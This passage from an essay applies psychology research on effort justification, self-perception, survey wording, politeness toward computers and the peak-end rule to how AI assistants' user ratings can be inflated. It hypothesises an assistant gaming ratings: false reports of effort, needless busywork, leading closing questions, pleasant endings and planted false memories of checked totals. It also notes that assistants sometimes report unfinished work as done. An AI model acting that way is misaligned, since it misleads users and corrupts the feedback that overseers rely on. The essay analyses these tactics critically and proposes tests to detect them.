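This is hard to explain by dissonance alone, since someone who has worked for nothing should have even more to justify. Pride in having managed something explains it better. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood later found the IKEA effect in five- and six-year-olds but not in three- and four-year-olds, which suggests that it develops with age. Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, in *Effort paradox redux*, list two mechanisms besides dissonance. People learn from their culture that hard work is valuable, and effort can itself become enjoyable if rewards have often followed it.

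Work done jointly with an assistant could benefit in the same way. In the budget session, the user uploaded the statements and set the limits, so they may think of the spreadsheet as their own. An assistant could strengthen that feeling by leaving the user a satisfying last step, such as entering the savings target that completes the sheet. The Lego experiment suggests, though, that the hour of work is unlikely to add anything to the rating if the spreadsheet fails to open or the user has to start again the next day.

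### Effort people see

People also value things more when they believe someone else worked hard on them, a rule of thumb psychologists call the effort heuristic. In 2004, Justin Kruger and his colleagues gave readers the same poem, telling some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. The readers who were told 18 hours liked the poem more and thought a magazine would pay more for it. The researchers found the same pattern with paintings and medieval armor. For the armor, the effect was stronger when participants saw only a blurry picture, presumably because they had less to judge by. When Ignazio Ziano and his colleagues repeated the poem and painting experiments in 2023, the results were mixed.

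The reader of the poem has done no extra work, so has no effort to justify. The heuristic is often sensible because careful work tends to take longer. It misleads people when they can't see the effort and have to rely on what they are told about it, or when the effort made no difference to the result.

Ryan Buell and Michael Norton applied the idea to websites in 2011. They built a simulated travel site that either returned flights instantly or made people wait while it displayed which airlines it was searching. The flights were identical, but people could prefer the slower site if they watched it apparently working. Buell and Norton called this the "labor illusion". Part of the explanation was reciprocity, as people felt the site had gone to some trouble for them and wanted to give something back. In a simulated dating service, however, people who got a poor match were less satisfied if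 the service had shown them its work.

Many assistants now display a "thinking" label or running notes while they prepare an answer. The labor illusion suggests that this display could raise ratings by itself. But a model that computes for longer often gives a better answer, so a correlation between waiting time and ratings wouldn't show inflation. To test for inflation, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same finished answer and vary only the wait and the display. Reports of effort raise a similar problem. When an assistant writes that it went through the bank statements line by line, a true report helps the user judge how reliable the budget is, but if the assistant only skimmed them, the user is relying on work it didn't do.

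### More questions, higher satisfaction

An assistant can make a user work without seeming unreasonable by asking clarifying questions. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested such questions with 24 people and two chatbots built on GPT-4. One answered immediately. The other first asked three, five or seven questions, with eight participants assigned to each number. Every participant put three questions to each chatbot. The researchers took these from Reddit and sorted them by how well they suited a conversation. "What to do when you are feeling lost in life?" scored high, and "What is a newsstand?" scored low. Participants rated their satisfaction, and nine crowd workers read each conversation and rated how helpful it was.

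| Clarifying questions | Satisfaction, conversational topics (1–5) | Satisfaction, simple topics (1–5) | Helpfulness to outside raters, conversational topics (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 4.36 | 3.96 |
| Three | 3.44 | 4.13 | 4.00 |
| Five | 3.57 | 4.20 | 4.08 |
| Seven | 4.33 | 4.17 | 3.89 |

On conversational topics, participants were more satisfied after seven questions than after none (p = 0.041). Effort justification might explain this. The participants who answered seven questions were the most satisfied, even though they leaned towards saying there had been too many. Outside raters, who had done none of the work, thought these conversations no more helpful than the immediate answers.

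The simpler explanation is that the answers were better for the people who received them. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to base its final answer on what the participant had said, so someone asking how to make friends got advice suited to their own habits. The participant could tell whether the advice fitted, but a crowd worker who had never met them could not. This also explains why satisfaction didn't rise on simple topics, where there was little to tailor. Dissonance theory would predict the reverse. Seven questions about a newsstand are much harder to justify than seven questions about feeling lost, so they should have produced more inflation. (Satisfaction with the simple topics started at 4.36, however, which left less room for it to rise.)

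The result may also be due to chance. The average of 4.33 comes from only 12 conversations, asking three or five questions produced no gain, and a p-value of 0.041 would not be significant after correcting for even two comparisons. A better test would ask users seven questions and then give half of them an answer that ignored their replies. If that half were still more satisfied than users who got the same answer immediately, the questions themselves would be raising satisfaction.

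### Pointless steps and steps that teach

Suppose the bank statements in the budget session contain 90 payments, and the assistant asks the user to label each one by hand. At 20 seconds per payment, this takes half an hour, though the assistant could have done it in a few seconds. The user works through the payments one at a time and never sees the yearly totals. If effort justification applies, the reported rating might rise from 8 to 8.5. The informed rating would fall from 5 to perhaps 4.5, because the budget is no better and the user has lost half an hour.

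In another version, the assistant labels the payments itself and asks the user to check six large bills against the statements, which takes five minutes. The user sees a $1,200 insurance payment in March, finds it budgeted at $10 a month, and corrects that to $100. The informed rating rises to perhaps 7, because the budget is now right and the user knows how to check the next one.

The reported rating may well go down, say to a 7, because the user has just caught the assistant in a mistake and may wonder what else is wrong. A company comparing the two versions by rating would prefer the half hour of labeling, although the five-minute check was far more useful. It is a separate question whether training alone would lead an assistant to do this.

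Knowledge is easier to measure than justification, so the company could randomly assign users to label payments themselves or have the assistant do it, then ask them a week later roughly how much they spend on food and when their insurance is due. If those who did the labeling know no more than the others and their budgets are no more accurate, but still rate the session higher, the extra points are probably inflation.

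### When effort backfires

People usually value something less the more effort it requires, which Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola call effort discounting. The work itself is also usually unpleasant. A meta-analysis of 358 tasks, with more than 4,670 participants, found that people who reported more mental effort also reported more frustration, stress and irritation (PsyPost's *New study confirms thinking hard feels unpleasant*). In Huang and colleagues' pilot sessions, ten or more clarifying questions tired people out.

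Whether users chose the effort probably affects whether it raises or lowers their ratings. Ying Zhang and her colleagues reported in 2011 that effort made people value a goal more if they felt they had chosen it, and less if they felt it had been imposed on them. A user who asks to learn budgeting may be proud of an hour's work, but one who asked for a finished spreadsheet and was given exercises will probably be angry, and can easily close the window. Aronson and Mills's participants had come to a laboratory and wanted to join the group, and Dutch students who dropped out of an initiation couldn't join that organization that year. People using an assistant seldom have such strong reasons to stay.

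When users leave, the average rating can rise even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 100 people start a budget session, and 70 of them would rate it 8 and 30 would rate it 5. If everyone finishes, the average is

(70 × 8 + 30 × 5) / 100 = 7.1

Now the assistant adds a tedious half hour, and the 30 less enthusiastic users give up before they reach the rating form. The remaining 70 give an average rating of 8. A company that looked only at completed forms would conclude that the extra work had made people appreciate the budget more. Cimino suggests that hazing may work similarly, by driving out less committed recruits. A company can check for this by counting how many people started a session but never rated it.

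## Self-perception and consistency, 1966 onwards

Dissonance and effort justification both start from an opinion that conflicts with what a person has said or done. Festinger and Carlsmith's students, for example, knew that turning pegs was dull. But many users reach a rating form without such a definite opinion. They have worked on a budget for 90 minutes and it seems fine, and then the company asks them to rate it from 1 to 10. The American psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people in this position infer what they think from what they have done.

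### Bem's theory

Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1965. EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)* divides it into two claims. The first is that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their behavior and its circumstances. The second is that when their inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they must make this inference as an outside observer would. For example, someone who empties a large plate in five minutes may decide they were hungrier than they had thought.

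The theory explains Festinger and Carlsmith's result differently. An observer who hears a student praise a boring task for $20 will put the praise down to the money, but will be more inclined to believe a student who got only $1. Bem proposed that the students judged themselves in the same way. John Sivacek explains in a dissertation at Michigan State University that, under this theory, people judge their own credibility objectively, with no unpleasant drive toward consistency. Bem also described the experiment to people who had not taken part, and they guessed that the student paid less had liked the task more. This makes the inference look natural, but it doesn't prove that the original students made it.

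The two theories make different predictions about an assistant's users. Dissonance should affect only those who doubt what they are praising. Self-perception should affect users who have no firm view, and they would feel nothing unusual. Its effect should be weaker when users can see another reason for what they said, such as politeness.

Psychologists spent years looking for an experiment that would decide between the theories. One idea was to remind people of their original opinion before measuring whether it had changed. A reminder should make the contradiction more obvious, so dissonance theory seems to predict more change. It also strengthens the inner cue, so self-perception theory predicts less. Greenwald (1975) set out these predictions and doubted that such tests could settle the matter. If the reminder reduced the change, for instance, a defender of dissonance theory could reply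 that people find it harder to abandon an opinion they have just recalled, and so reduce their discomfort another way.

### Where each theory applies

Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper suggested in *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) that each theory was right about different cases. They divided the positions on an issue into those a person finds acceptable, even if not ideal, and those the person rejects. Self-perception explains what happens when people endorse an acceptable position, and dissonance explains what happens when they endorse one they reject.

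Suppose a user privately thinks the budget deserves a 6 and would accept anything from 5 to 8 as fair. If the assistant gets the user to call it "pretty good", which is about a 7, the user may conclude that they like it that much. If the user instead tells their partner that it is flawless, they have said something they reject and may feel uncomfortable about it.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper tested this by giving some people something external to blame for any tension they felt. Someone who blames the tension on their surroundings doesn't need to relieve it by changing their mind. Given this explanation, people who had endorsed a position they rejected no longer changed their attitudes, as dissonance theory predicts. People who had endorsed an acceptable position still did, which suggests that discomfort didn't cause their change. When David Ronis and Anthony Greenwald challenged this division,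 Fazio and his colleagues replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory could explain all the existing results by itself.

The 1977 experiment measured attitude change by comparing people who had a choice about what they endorsed with people who had little. The 39-laboratory replication of 2024 found no difference between such groups, which casts doubt on the dissonance half of the result. It provides little evidence about the self-perception half, because most of its students were arguing for higher fees, which they firmly opposed. An assistant's users are more often in the situation that Fazio and his colleagues explained by self-perception, since their praise for a session usually goes only a little further than what they already think.

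### What people can recall

If people infer their opinions from their behavior only when they have little other information, those who know a subject well should do so less. Wood (1982), in *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory*, tested this with students at the University of Massachusetts. She gave them two minutes to list their beliefs about protecting the environment, and also asked them to list things they had done about it. One to two weeks later, she asked some of them to present arguments for environmental protection to two people on campus. She offered half of these students $5 and the other half nothing. She measured each student's opinion again as soon as they agreed, before they presented anything.

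Most of the students already favored protecting the environment, so agreeing to argue for it should not have caused dissonance. Among those who had listed little, the ones offered $5 attributed their decision less to their own beliefs and ended up less favorable than the unpaid ones. Students who had listed more attributed their decision to their beliefs whether or not they were paid, and they stayed favorable. In a separate experiment, students read an interview in which a graduate student argued against environmental protection, and those who could recall little moved further toward his view.

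Wood measured how much students could recall but did not vary it, so those who listed more may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about the issue. A Dutch study, *On the nature of attitude–behavior relations* (Holland, Verplanken and Van Knippenberg, 2002), found a similar pattern when people could donate money to Greenpeace some time after their attitudes to it were measured. Strong attitudes predicted who would donate, while weak attitudes did not but shifted afterwards to match what people had done.

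What people recall also depends on the question. Gerald Salancik and Mary Conway showed this in 1975. In one experiment, they randomly gave students one of two lists of statements about religious behavior and asked which statements applied to them. One list said that the student did religious things "on occasion" and unreligious things "frequently". The other reversed the adverbs. People agree more readily that they do something on occasion than that they do it frequently, so the first list led students to acknowledge mostly religious behavior. These students then described themselves as more religious than the others did.

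The same trick would work in a survey about an assistant. Suppose that in a month of use the assistant saved someone time on five occasions and made five mistakes. Asked whether it occasionally saved them time, the user says yes, and asked whether it frequently made mistakes, they say no. If the questions are instead whether it frequently saved them time and occasionally made mistakes, the answers are no and yes. Every answer is honest, but the user then gives an overall rating with either the five successes or the five mistakes fresh in mind.

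Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin repeated the method in 1981 with questions about environmental behavior. The wording changed how students described themselves only if their attitudes were already poorly formed. Similar questions about a budget probably wouldn't sway an accountant, but they might sway someone making their first budget, who is also less likely to notice the insurance error.

### From a small request to a large one

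People also tend to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to. The best-known demonstration is the "foot-in-the-door" effect, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser showed in 1966. They asked homeowners in California to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front yards. According to a W. W. Norton textbook, only 17 percent agreed. They had first asked another group to display a three-inch sign reading "Be a Safe Driver", and nearly all agreed. Two weeks later, 76 percent of this group agreed to the large sign.

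Freedman and Fraser also tried small requests that were less similar to the large one, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful. Just under half of those people then agreed to the sign about driving. A different person made the second request, so the homeowners weren't trying to look consistent to someone they had already met. Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing to the first request leads people to see themselves as people who help with good causes. This explanation is close to Bem's account.

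The 76 percent is much larger than the effect in later research. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and his colleagues pooled the first 15 years of studies and found a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. The original groups had only about two dozen households each. The self-perception explanation is also in doubt, and Sivacek collected evidence against it.

Foot-in-the-door studies measure whether people agree to do something, while a rating is a judgment. If an assistant asks "Does this look right so far?" every ten minutes, the user's small approvals may make them more willing to fill in a survey or pay for a subscription, but won't necessarily make them think more of the budget. The questions may also be useful, because one could lead the user to spot the $10 insurance figure.

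### Being asked for an opinion

A survey can affect people even if its questions are neutral. *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects* (Dholakia and Morwitz, 2002) reports a field experiment at a financial services firm. The researchers surveyed some customers about their satisfaction, then tracked both surveyed and unsurveyed customers through the firm's records. According to Genroe's *How customer surveys can affect customer purchase behaviors*, surveyed customers were three times as likely to open new accounts and half as likely to leave. The effects grew for months and were still present a year later.

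One explanation is that answering a question about satisfaction leads people to form a judgment they would not otherwise have formed, or makes an existing one easier to recall. A customer who has told an interviewer that they are satisfied can then draw on that answer the next time they choose a bank. On this account, a survey should make happy customers more loyal and unhappy ones less so. Average loyalty rises because most of a firm's customers are reasonably happy.

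Later work by Dholakia and two colleagues complicates this. Rice Business' *Customer Satisfaction Surveys Can Change What You Buy Next* reports that customers who had filled in a survey were at first less likely to buy the same product or service again, however they had felt about it, and that the gains came later. If surveys only strengthened existing opinions, satisfied customers should not have become less likely to buy again. In field studies, people who agree to a survey may also be more loyal to begin with, so the comparison is fair only if people who refused are still counted in the group that was asked.

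These studies measured what customers did, so they don't show that a survey raises the next rating. Chezy Ofir and Itamar Simonson found in 2001 that customers who expected to evaluate a service rated it lower, apparently because they looked for faults while using it. An assistant that says at the start that it will ask for a rating might therefore get a lower one than an assistant that asks without warning. The lower rating might also be closer to the informed rating, since a user who is looking for faults is more likely to find the insurance error.

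### Opening with what went well

Companies can influence customers more by choosing what to ask first. Sterling Bone and his colleagues tested this in two field experiments (*Mere Measurement Plus*, 2017). In the first, some customers of a national chain received a survey that opened with a request to describe what had gone well during their purchase. Over the following year, they spent 8.25 percent more than customers whose survey lacked this opening. In the second, a positive opening also increased purchases by a software company's customers.

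Both groups in this comparison answered a survey, so being surveyed can't by itself explain the extra spending. The purchases of customers who got the positive opening had gone no better than the other group's, but these customers had to recall something good and put it into words, much as Salancik and Conway's students had to acknowledge religious behavior.

A question such as "What went well?" also presupposes that something did. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) studied answers to such questions in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*. An interviewer asked young women some questions that presupposed they were outgoing, such as what they would do to liven up a party, and others that presupposed they were shy, such as when they had felt left out of a group. The same women answered both sets, and most people can give examples of both outgoing and shy behavior. The researchers then had 155 male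 students rate how outgoing the women were.

| What the students heard | Outgoing questions (1–7) | Shy questions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 4.98 | 3.77 |
| Answers only | 5.47 | 3.49 |
| Questions and answers | 5.25 | 3.66 |

Students who heard no tape gave an average of 4.40. Those who heard only the questions noticed the bias. Those who also heard the answers thought the questions no more biased than students who had heard nothing did. In a second experiment, the researchers told listeners that the questions had been picked at random from a fishbowl. The listeners then stopped drawing conclusions from the questions but still drew them from the answers.

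A manager who reads a hundred replies to "What did you like about the assistant?" is in the same position as these listeners. The replies are sincere and specific, and the manager can easily forget that the question allowed only favourable ones. Swann and his colleagues measured what the listeners thought but not how the women came to see themselves. In 1981, however, Fazio, Effrein and Falender had already found that answering such questions also changed how people described themselves afterwards.

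Asking people for good points can backfire if they have trouble finding them. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked people for either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behavior. Those who had to find twelve rated themselves as less assertive, presumably because they took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't. Craig Fox applied this to course evaluations in 2006. Students who had to list ten ways to improve a course rated it higher than those who had to list two, because ten criticisms are hard to think of. An assistant that asks users for ten ways it could improve may look humble and still raise its rating.

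### Computers that ask about themselves

People's evaluations also depend on who asks for them. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass give the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people "How am I doing?" People tend to tell the mayor in person that he is doing well, and may be franker when a pollster calls that evening. Reeves and Nass predicted that people would treat a computer the same way, even though it has no feelings to hurt.

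Twenty-two people learned some facts about Americans from a computer that displayed only text and buttons. The computer presented 20 facts, gave a test, marked the answers and then displayed a message saying that the computer had done a great job. Half of the participants evaluated the computer on the same machine. The others crossed the room and answered identical questions about it on a second computer. Those who stayed rated the first computer higher on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "accurate", "friendly" and "helpful", and their answers varied less.

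Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published two such experiments in 1999, with 30 people in each. Everyone had seen the computer praise itself, so the praise can't explain the difference. The result was the same when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer, and when the experiment used recorded voices.

Participants denied that they had been polite to a machine or ever would be. All of them used computers every day, and some could program. None of them said they had thought about the programmer. Those who used two machines assumed that one person had programmed both, so if they were being polite to the programmer, moving to the second machine should not have made them more frank. Reeves and Nass conclude that the politeness was automatic.

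With about ten people in each group, these experiments can't show how large the effect is. The computers were also very different from an assistant that remembers what users told it and answers in full sentences. Such an assistant gives users more reason to be polite, but people now have years of practice at ignoring software's requests for feedback.

The smaller variation could cause as much trouble as the higher average. Suppose half of the users privately think their session deserved an 8 and half think it deserved a 4. If the second group politely gives a 6 instead, the average rises from 6 to 7, but the gap between good and bad sessions shrinks from four points to two, so the company learns less from the ratings.

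Claude Code's prompt, "How is Claude doing this session?", refers to Claude in the third person, but it appears inside the program the user has been working with. Users could therefore read it as coming from a pollster or from Claude itself. An experimenter could compare users' answers with their answers to "How am I doing?" and to the original question emailed the next day.

### Three ways to end the budget session

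Suppose the user has finished the budget, which still contains the insurance error, and the rating form is about to appear. The assistant could add any of three sentences. The evidence for each comes from the experiments above, which used surveys, students or older computers rather than a modern AI assistant.

The first lever is the question "What helped you most today?" A user might answer with a line about the duplicate rent payment that the assistant caught. The question implies that something helped and brings the best moment to mind, and the user may then infer from their own answer that the session went well. Bone and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence for this lever, because they took place at real companies and changed only how the survey opened. But they measured spending, so it is only a reasonable guess that the question would also raise ratings. The user would probably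 stand by a rating point given for the rent payment, but might withdraw it on learning that the assistant never asks what went wrong.

The second is "Earlier you told me this was exactly what you needed." The user wrote that 20 minutes into the session, after the assistant had sorted the bank statements. If self-perception applies, the user takes the remark as evidence of their own opinion, and they may also want to stay consistent with it. This sentence has the weakest evidence of the three. Foot-in-the-door studies concern requests, and their average effect is small. Wood's results suggest that people discount their own past actions when they can see another reason for them, and most people thank an assistant out of habit. The user may also remember that the remark was about the statements, not the budget. The sentence would probably work best on someone who has no clear opinion of the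 budget and has forgotten the context. A company could test this by having the assistant quote the thanks to a random half of the users who had given any, then comparing the two groups' ratings.

The third is "How would you rate my help, from 1 to 10?" Here users would give a higher rating out of politeness. The evidence for this is the most direct, because Nass and his colleagues tested this situation with computers, but it is old and comes from fewer than a hundred people. A user who politely says 8 may not believe the budget deserves an 8, so a separate survey the next day might get a more candid 7. But the user may enter 8 on the company's form as well, to be consistent with what they told the assistant or to avoid thinking about it again.

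## How endings, praise and recalled progress shape memory, 1984–2022

Users rate a session after it has ended, and few people can recall 90 minutes in detail. They fill the gaps with what they assume happened and what they have heard since, so an assistant's closing message can affect what they remember as well as what they say.

### Remembering progress that never happened

In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed that people can remember an improvement they haven't made. They asked undergraduates who had signed up for a study skills course to rate their own skills, then randomly assigned them to take the course or join a waiting list. After the course, both groups tried to recall their original ratings. Students who had taken it remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list made no consistent error. The course didn't improve grades,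 but the students who had taken it still expected to do better in their exams, and months later they remembered their grades for that term as better than they were.

People judge their progress by comparing where they are now with where they think they started. A student who rated her note-taking 5 out of 10 before the course, and still rates it 5 afterwards, has made no progress by her own account. But if she remembers starting at 3, she seems to have gained two points. Conway and Ross proposed that people work out their old ratings instead of retrieving them. The student assumes that a study course helps people study, so she concludes that she must have been worse before it.

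A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes the same illusion in therapy. A client who strongly expects to recover may recall the original symptoms as worse than they were, so that even a useless treatment seems very effective. The textbook also warns that people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and that many would have felt better soon anyway. Similarly, someone who first tries a budgeting assistant after an unusually expensive month will probably spend less the next month, whatever the assistant does. Researchers need a comparison group to detect either illusion, and in Conway and Ross's experiment this was the waiting list.

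Looking back can also exaggerate a real benefit. In *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms*, patients who had surgery for a hernia or to remove the gallbladder recalled more improvement than their ratings before and after the operation showed. In *Evaluation of a Workplace Active Rest Program in Office Workers*, most of the benefits appeared only when staff looked back. Ratings from before and after the program showed noticeable improvement only in the neck muscles.

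A lower recalled starting point isn't always a mistake. In *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students*, 295 Japanese students rated both their current and their earlier empathy after a training course. This method helps because people who know little about a skill can't judge how much of it they have. A student might sincerely give herself a 7 before the course, learn how much she had been missing, and then give her earlier self a 4. This explanation fits Conway and Ross's result less well, because they asked students what they had *reported*, and that question had a right answer.

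In the budget session, the assistant could close with "When we started, you had no idea where your money was going." If the user had a fair idea, the sentence makes them remember knowing less than they did and credit the session with progress they didn't make. If the user had never thought about yearly bills, the sentence is roughly true, and they would have no reason to take back any points it added to their rating. To test the sentence's effect on memory, a company could ask users at the start how well they understand their spending, show the closing line to a random half of them, and then ask everyone to recall their first answer.

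### The hello-goodbye effect

In 1948 the American psychologist Starke Hathaway described a related problem in psychotherapy, later called the hello-goodbye effect. Patients tend to present themselves as badly off when they arrive for treatment, which shows that they need help. When they leave, they tend to present themselves as healthy, partly out of gratitude to the therapist. If a patient's distress is 6 out of 10 throughout, but they report an 8 at the first meeting and a 5 at the last, their file shows a three-point improvement.

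Keeping the original ratings would have corrected the memories of Conway and Ross's students, but it doesn't help here, because the patient's ratings were already wrong when the patient gave them. It also isn't always clear why the first rating is too high. *Not just spontaneous remission* suggests that patients may exaggerate on a screening form to get help. It also mentions that the form may make people more aware of their symptoms, so that they overreport them at first without meaning to.

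The goodbye half resembles the politeness that Nass and his colleagues found people show towards computers. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* is a case study of a man with lifelong depression who was in his fourth course of therapy at a research program. He gave every session an almost perfect score for depth. His therapist's scores were lower, varied much more, and were uncorrelated with his. We can't tell from a single case who was right, and the man may really have found every session deep. But a therapist can't use scores that never change to learn which sessions worked.

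Some users will open with a remark like "I'm hopeless with money." If the assistant quotes this 90 minutes later, when presenting a finished spreadsheet, the user compares the result with the worst thing they said about themselves. The quotation is accurate, but the user may never have meant the remark literally.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

People also remember some moments of an experience better than others. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Donald Redelmeier published an experiment in which 32 men twice put a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they kept the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then left it in for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to 15°C. The warmer water was still painful, but less so for most of them.

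The men then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though it contained all the pain of the short trial plus another half-minute. Their choice seems to have depended on the ending. Of the 21 men who reported that their pain had eased during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested the idea in a hospital in a randomized trial published in 2003. According to Coglode's *Peak-End Rule*, a short guide for designers, they divided 682 colonoscopy patients into two groups and extended the procedure for one group by adding a less uncomfortable period at the end. During this period, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum, which is unpleasant but hurts less than having it move.

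Patients who had the longer procedure rated their pain in the final moments at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group. They also rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 compared with 4.9), a modest difference but a useful one for a hospital. Over the following years they were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy (odds ratio 1.41). The trial is stronger evidence than the cold-water experiment because it was much larger and the patients were having a procedure they needed.

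### The peak-end average

Kahneman and his colleagues explained results like these with the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its ending. In its simplest form, the remembered rating is

(peak + end) / 2

The length of the experience doesn't appear in the formula. The researchers called people's disregard for length "duration neglect".

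The formula can be applied to the budget session if the user reports every five minutes how pleasant it is, from 0 to 10. Going through payments is dull, and for 80 minutes the answer is 4. It rises to 8 for five minutes when the assistant catches the duplicate rent payment. The last five minutes go on saving the file, and the answer is 4 again. The average over the session is

(85 × 4 + 5 × 8) / 90 = 4.2

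while the peak-end average is (8 + 4) / 2, or 6. The assistant could instead spend the last five minutes congratulating the user, who enjoys this enough to answer 8. Or it could leave the ending alone and finish the dull part 40 minutes sooner.

| Version of the session | Average of all moments | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes, ordinary ending | 4.2 | 6 |
| 90 minutes, congratulations at the end | 4.4 | 8 |
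| 50 minutes, ordinary ending | 4.4 | 6 |

The insurance bill is still wrong in all three versions. But if people remember sessions as the formula predicts, five minutes of congratulations raise the score by two points, and saving the user 40 minutes doesn't change it.

A peak can also be unpleasant, and the assistant can't undo it by writing a pleasant last paragraph. If the assistant deleted the spreadsheet after an hour and had to rebuild it, that might be the most intense moment of the session, and the user might rate it 0. Even with an ending rated 8, the peak-end average would be only 4.

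### What the 2022 meta-analysis can and can't show

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes from studies of how people evaluate past experiences. The peak-end average correlated strongly with people's later evaluations (r = 0.581, 95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), and this held under all conditions they examined. It predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the trend over time did. The effect of duration was close to zero.

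However, the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end average. The two averages are usually correlated, since a session that goes well tends to have good high points and a good ending. A user who enjoyed most of the session will therefore give a high rating and report a pleasant ending, even if the ending had no special influence on the rating.

In the table above, the closing congratulations add two points if memory follows the peak-end average, but only about 0.2 if it follows the average of all moments. A correlation of 0.58 is compatible with either. Only experiments that change nothing but the ending can distinguish the two, and their results are mixed. The colonoscopy trial found an effect, but in 2016 Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis argued that people don't inherently give endings too much weight.

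The rule also seems to work less well for longer and more varied experiences. In 2008 Simon Kemp and his colleagues followed students on vacation and found that peaks and endings did not predict especially well how happy the students later remembered being. Users surveyed about their past three months with an assistant may be in a similar position. The "end" of that period could be the last message, the last session or the last week.

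In a study of well-being, Back (2025) found that peak and end effects depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and on whether a peak or an end meant a single moment, a day or a week. A company might therefore get answers that depend less on the ending if it asked "How realistic is the food limit?", which would require the user to think about the budget, rather than "How was your session?", which the user could answer from a general feeling.

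### A better session or a better memory

The consultancy SUE Behavioural Design explains that Kahneman distinguished an "experiencing self", which lives through each moment, from a "remembering self", which sums them up afterwards. The two conflicted in the cold-water experiment, where the long trial was worse to live through, yet most of the men preferred to repeat it.

The better memory may itself have benefited the colonoscopy patients. They went through more discomfort but were more likely to come back for a repeat examination, which can find a cancer early. Most would probably stand by their rating if a doctor explained why the procedure had taken longer. They might say they would rather have a slightly longer unpleasant morning if it didn't bother them afterwards.

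The budget user's case is different because the congratulations are pleasant at the time. They raise the average of all moments from 4.2 to 4.4, a small but real improvement in how the session felt. Under the peak-end rule, the remembered rating rises by two points, and 1.8 of those come from how memory weights the ending. Neither figure measures whether the budget works. The user wanted a plan that would last the year, so their informed rating would depend mainly on the insurance bill and hardly at all on how they felt in the last five minutes.

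Giving extra weight to the ending is often reasonable, though. The user sees the finished budget at the end of the session, and an hour of confusion matters less if it led to a good one. Weighting the ending becomes a problem when the assistant makes it pleasant in ways unrelated to the result. An assistant that finished with "I guessed the insurance figure, so please check it" would make the ending slightly less pleasant but considerably improve the budget.

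Repeated use limits what a good ending can achieve. UX Tigers, a commentary on software design, notes that the rule describes the memory of one episode, so a product that annoys people daily keeps giving them new bad memories. It accepts asking for a rating when a task is naturally complete, but calls using a well-timed request to cover for a bad product "self-deception with a dashboard". By that standard, an assistant shouldn't ask for a rating just after catching the duplicate rent payment, when the score is likely to be inflated.

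### Information after the experience

What people learn after an experience ends can also change their memory of it. In a 1999 study, Kathryn Braun varied the quality of orange juice, adding salt and vinegar to make some of it taste bad. After the tasting, some participants saw advertising that praised the juice's flavor. They remembered the juice as tasting better than other participants did, even if they had drunk the bad version.

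Braun proposed that people confused the source of what they knew. When they tried to recall the taste, they remembered words from the advertisement, such as "sweet" and "refreshing", and mistook them for their own impressions. Someone who is persuaded by an advertisement can reconsider if they learn that it was dishonest, but someone who misremembers the taste has no reason to, since as far as they know they are relying on their own experience.

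Unlike an advertisement, which is the same for everyone, a chatbot can talk to a person about their own memory. In 2024 Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions about it, five of them misleading, while a control group answered none of these. One misleading question implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had arrived on foot. The first group answered in a written survey, the second to a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third to a chatbot that ran on a language model. The language-model chatbot agreed with mistaken answers and elaborated on them.

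The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition, and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people on about 36 percent of the misleading questions. A week later, the number of false memories had not fallen, and the chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group was.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues followed this in 2025 with an experiment that more closely resembled an assistant's closing summary. After 180 people read an article, some read a summary of it and others discussed it with a chatbot. Both the summaries and the conversations were either honest or subtly false. Misleading summaries increased false memories, and misleading conversations increased them more. The result suggests that an assistant could affect memory more by asking "Remember how we checked the totals?" than by stating in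 a final paragraph that the totals had been checked.

If the user with the budget remembers checking the totals, they may give the session an 8 because they think they verified the result themselves. Assistants sometimes report unfinished work as done, so one could realistically write such a sentence. But participants in both experiments were recalling a video or an article they could no longer look at, whereas a user can usually scroll up through the conversation. Misremembering a robber's car also differs from overrating a service, and of the three experiments, only Braun's measured how good people remembered something being.

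Misleading feedback can also lead people to report worse psychological symptoms, as van Helvoort, Otgaar and Merckelbach (2019) found in research covered by the Association for Psychological Science's *Misleading Feedback Could Make Psychological Symptoms Worse*. It is unclear whether the feedback also changed how bad people thought their past symptoms had been. If it did, an emotional support assistant that kept referring to "how low you were in March" could make March seem worse to the user and their recovery seem greater.

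### Praise from a computer

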